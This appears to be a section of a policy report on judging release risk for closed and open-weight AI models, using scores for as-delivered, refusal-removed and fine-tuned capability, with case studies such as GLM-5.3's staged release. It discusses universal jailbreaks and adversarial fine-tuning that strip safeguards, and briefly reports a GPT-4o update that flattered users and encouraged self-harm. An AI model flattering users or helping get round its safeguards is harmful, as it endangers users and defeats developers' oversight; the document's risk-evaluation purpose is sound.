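### Closed models

For a closed model, R determines how strong the safeguards must be, because it shows roughly what the model would do for a user who got past all of them. If R is below the capability threshold, the level at which the developer's policy requires stronger protection, ordinary refusals and filters may be enough. If R is above the threshold, the developer needs strong safeguards, and the as-delivered test shows whether its safeguards are strong enough.

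The developer therefore also needs a limit for D. Suppose a model has an R of 70% and the developer will accept a D of at most 10%. After two days of expert jailbreaking, D is 5% and the model passes. In the second week, the testers find a universal jailbreak, D rises to 60%, and the model fails, although its weights and R haven't changed. The developer can add a filter against the jailbreak and test again. It can do the same if someone finds a new jailbreak after the release.

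A developer can also restrict who can use the model. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Anthropic offers Mythos, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards, only to vetted organisations. These customers get something close to R in hacking, so the protection depends on the vetting.

M matters for a closed model if someone other than the developer can train it. Thieves could copy the weights, the developer could publish them later, and customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can already do some training. A high M is a reason to guard the weights closely and limit customers' fine-tuning, even when R is low.

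### Open weights

D counts for much less in an open release, because the developer loses its filters, its monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

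The adaptation test therefore carries most of the decision, although D still describes what people who never use an altered copy will get.

### Verdicts on the invented model

The hypothetical model with a D of 5%, an R of 40% and an M of 50% can pass or fail depending on how it is released. In this example, the developer's capability threshold is 45%, and the best existing open-weight model scores 48% with the same training, tasks and tools.

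For a closed release, the developer compares R with the threshold. R is 40%, so the model stays below the 45% threshold even for a user with a perfect jailbreak, and the policy requires no special safeguards. The existing safeguards already hold back most of the model's ability, since D is 5%. The developer can release the model but should protect the weights, because a thief who fine-tuned them could reach 50%.

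But if the evaluator used 100 tasks, an R of 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true value could be above the 45% threshold. A cautious developer would treat the model as over the threshold and rely on the as-delivered test to show that its safeguards suffice.

For an open release, the developer looks at M, which is 50% and above the threshold. It has to keep the weights private if the threshold is an absolute limit. It can publish them under a rule based only on what the release would add, because attackers can already train the rival model to score 48%, and the two-point difference is far less than the margin of error on 100 tasks.

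Now suppose nobody has fine-tuned the rival, and the evaluator knows only that it scores 35% without fine-tuning. The new model then seems to add 15 points and to be the first open model above the threshold, so a developer using the marginal rule would withhold it. Both models are the same as before, and 13 of the 15 points come from fine-tuning only the new one.

| Release and rule | Comparison | Rival trained (48%) | Rival not trained (35%) |
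|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | R of 40% against the threshold of 45% | Release | Release |
| Open, absolute limit | M of 50% against the threshold of 45% | Withhold | Withhold |
| Open, marginal rule | M of 50% against the rival's score | 2 points added: release | 15 points added: withhold |

The rival's untrained score still shows the most the new model could add. An attacker can always use the rival as it is, so, leaving measurement error aside, the rival provides at least 35% and the new model adds at most 15 points. If the developer could accept a 15-point increase, it would not need to train the rival. The same reasoning supports Wallace and colleagues' conclusion about gpt-oss, which had only a small lead over untrained rivals. In the invented case, a 15-point increase would be unacceptable, so the evaluator should train the rival before the developer decides.

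### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the danger a model poses on its own, while marginal risk is the danger its release adds to what people can already do. The case for using marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can easily get an equally good one elsewhere. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning but add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

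OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases because, as Wallace and colleagues explain, a developer can do little to intervene once the weights are public. The same fact could support a firmer absolute limit on risk, since the developer can't correct a mistake after release.

The main objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose every developer follows a rule that allows an open release if it adds no more than two points to the best open model's score. If the best model starts at 30%, the eighth release can reach 46%, above the 45% threshold, although all eight developers followed the rule. The 48% rival in the worked example could have reached its score through similar small increases. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn of this effect and want developers to review regularly whether the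 accumulated risk calls for a different threshold.

One reply is that a developer controls only its own release. If it holds back, a competitor will probably publish something similar within months, leaving the world with the same risk and one fewer useful model. This describes one company's position fairly, but it is a weak defence of the rule because every competitor can make the same argument about the others. Governments or an agreement among developers could change the outcome for all of them.

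A more promising reply keeps the marginal comparison but measures every release against the same starting model. If developers started from the 30% model and allowed a total increase of ten points, the fifth release would reach 40% and the sixth would fail. Someone would have to choose the starting model and update the tests as they became too easy. Still, the rule would limit the total increase, which a comparison with the latest rival cannot do.

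Defenders of marginal risk can also argue that society adapts. A hacking skill that would have caused great damage in 2025 may do less once companies use similar models to find and repair flaws in their software. Tse and colleagues build this into their thresholds, so a model with the same abilities could be too dangerous to release now and acceptable later. The argument works better for software, where a company can install a repair in days, than for biology, where stockpiling vaccines or screening DNA orders takes much longer to organise.

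How much a release adds also depends on which models an attacker can already run. Suppose the new model scores 50% and runs on a home computer, while the rival that scores 48% needs five servers. A professional team that can run the rival gains two points from the release, while an ordinary user whose best home model scored 20% gains 30. A single figure would hide that difference, so the evaluator should estimate the addition separately for each type of attacker.

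Comparisons with closed models can also mislead, because an open model that is less capable than the leading closed model can still add a lot of risk. If the closed model has an R of 60% and a D of 5%, an open model with an M of 50% is less capable, but the closed model's safeguards keep most attackers from getting 60%. They can get 5%, or somewhat more with a good jailbreak, so the open release could give some of them ten times as much.

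### What developers' policies and official rules require

Under their frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare something like R with a capability threshold, and OpenAI also considers something like M when it plans to release the weights. OpenAI's April 2025 policy also allows marginal reasoning about closed models, since the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A series of such changes could still gradually raise the risk, as critics of marginal reasoning fear.

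Anthropic also tests models with their refusals removed, and it has varied access to its models according to their hacking ability. It kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Meta rated Muse Glimmer partly by comparing it with other open models, which is a form of marginal reasoning. Tse and colleagues write that developers acknowledge that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped, and cite Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework as an example. A developer that expects to see little of what happens after release has more reason to test thoroughly beforehand.

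The European Union's code of practice covers the most powerful general-purpose models, including openly licensed ones. According to Tse and colleagues, it requires their developers to evaluate the models, test them against attackers, report serious incidents and protect them from cyber attacks. Anyone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the changes significantly alter its capabilities, generality or systemic risk. This rule is useful for companies that build products on open models, but an anonymous attacker is unlikely to comply with it.

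The code also exempts a model from its commitments on protecting weights from theft if the model is less capable than one anybody can already download. This makes sense if the comparison covers dangerous abilities. A model could be weaker overall than the downloadable one but better at biology, and stealing it would then give the thief a new capability.

American guidance is voluntary as well. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published draft guidance on misuse of powerful models that recommends weighing marginal risk. CAISI tests models but does not license them, and its results can come too late to affect a release. Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8.

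Two Chinese developers have worked on rules for releasing weights. Z.AI published a framework with Concordia AI in November 2026, and DeepSeek announced its own policy on December 3. DeepSeek's policy sets conditions for future releases, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so it does not close any existing model. According to Inc. Russia, the policy has three levels, based on how a model compares with its rivals in hacking, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, and loss of human control.

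| Risk level | Concordia AI and Z.AI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified copies. The developer can release the weights in full. | L1: the model is weaker than the best open models in the area. DeepSeek can release the weights after standard checks. |
| Middle | Yellow: the risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take further measures. Release is gradual or restricted. | L2: the model matches or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones. Release needs an extra assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee. |
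| Highest | Red: the model crosses a line set for its area. The developer suspends or postpones the release. | L3: the model matches or beats the best closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek must show an adequate safety margin, or it can delay, replace or limit the model. |

Tse and colleagues assign zones by absolute risk. The invented model cannot be green with an M of 50%, because the developer would have to accept the risk from modified copies as well. If the 45% threshold is an early-warning line, the model is yellow and the developer can consider a restricted release. If 45% marks an unacceptable danger, the model is red. Marginal risk mainly affects how much testing the developer does. A model ahead of the closed leaders gets the most testing, and one far behind them gets a simpler evaluation.

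DeepSeek's levels depend on how a model compares with its rivals. The invented model would be L2 whether its rival scores 48% or 35%, provided the best closed models score higher. Fine-tuning the rival therefore wouldn't change the invented model's level, though it might affect the extra assessment. Levels can also change as rivals improve, so a model that was L3 in January could be L1 by December without becoming any less dangerous. It therefore matters a lot whether the standard checks for L1 include an absolute limit.

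Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will approve the weights and the hosted service separately, and will test models being considered for download with the service's protections switched off. Both steps are sensible, but these tests can understate R if the model's trained refusals remain, and they don't measure M without further training.

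Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should cross a threshold at a lower as-released score than a closed one. This is clearly right for a developer that knows only D, because a D of 5% is weak evidence of what the weights can do. A developer that uses M has already counted the effect of modification, and lowering the threshold by the full amount would count it twice. Some reduction is still reasonable, since M doesn't account for the absence of monitoring or the larger number of people who can try an attack.

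### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues' main example of staged access is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, the company announced the model and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.AI published the weights on the evening of August 28, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

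Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. His organisation later published its framework jointly with Z.AI, so he is not a disinterested observer, but the delay was a real change from posting the weights on launch day.

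Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and the model also became better at exploiting them. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Anthropic's model. Baptista and Chen report that in a separate test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. These are Z.AI's own figures, and nobody had independently verified them at launch.

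The jump on ExploitBench is also evidence about GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.AI produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. A team with comparable data, staff and computing could have started from the same weights and perhaps reached a similar score. GLM-5.2's M was therefore probably at least 54% for a very well-resourced attacker, more than twice its score as delivered. OpenAI had gained almost nothing by training gpt-oss on hacking a year earlier, but the GLM-5.3 result is a strong reason not to assume that this still holds.

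Z.AI's findings from the two weeks are less clear. The model card compares GLM-5.3's hacking scores with those of its rivals but gives no results from the safety evaluation. Tse and colleagues call adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open release, but their account of the GLM-5.3 release mentions no such test. The case shows that a developer can stage a release, but not how Z.AI combined its results or what score would have led it to withhold the weights.

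The delay may have helped defenders. Z.AI says its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and it warned affected organisations before it published the weights. But two weeks is a short time for volunteers to fix serious flaws and for everyone else to install the fixes. If defenders needed three months, the delay would have covered about a sixth of that.

Staging also offers no protection once it ends. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the public weights. Its licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This might restrain a large cloud company, but not a small host or someone running a private copy. The model card has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month, including repeat downloads by the same people. Even allowing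 for those repeats, Z.AI could not realistically recall the model.

### The dispute over open release

Three days after GLM-5.3 was announced, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts his warning with British and American tests in July, in which Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task. K3's failure is only weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher than K3 on the same benchmark in Z.AI's tests.

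The broader argument began before that launch. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. CBS News reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities. They also said defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face's experience that month supports this, since closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in and open ones did not.

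A release decision that counted only possible harm would also leave out benefits outside security. Tse and colleagues mention research that requires access to a model's internal workings, private use on a hospital's or company's own machines, and adaptation to languages that large developers neglect. Revolut, a European online bank, says it cut its coding costs by 90% by moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

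Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has since said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, responds that closed models also have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix vulnerabilities they can see.

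Gilbert's answer works better for flaws in software than for dangerous skills in a model. A company can replace a faulty program or open model with a better version, but an attacker who prefers the old model will keep it. Princen's claim is too simple to guide any particular release. Open weights remove some controls, but a weak open model may pose much less risk than a powerful closed one with poor safeguards.

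Both sides have money at stake, which is a reason to check their evidence but not to dismiss their arguments. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine, but he points out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Among the letter's signatories, NVIDIA sells chips and Microsoft rents servers to people who run open models.

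Evidence of real misuse is growing but hard to interpret. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In October, CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. Estimating marginal risk requires knowing how much the attackers would have achieved with a closed model or ordinary hacking tools, and neither finding establishes that. Defenders' gains are equally hard to count, because a prevented break-in usually leaves no public record.

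The size of closed models' lead also matters. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. If that is right, a closed developer's safeguards may give defenders only about four months before attackers can download a comparable model. Anthropic could take this as a reason to slow open releases, and the signatories could take it as a reason to give defenders open models quickly. The better choice depends on whether defenders can use the extra time, which may differ between hacking and biology.

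Some companies that built their reputation on open weights now decide model by model whether to publish them. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft would also let the government restrict overseas deployment of language models it considers "world-leading", so a developer might have to keep such a model's weights in China regardless of its own test results.
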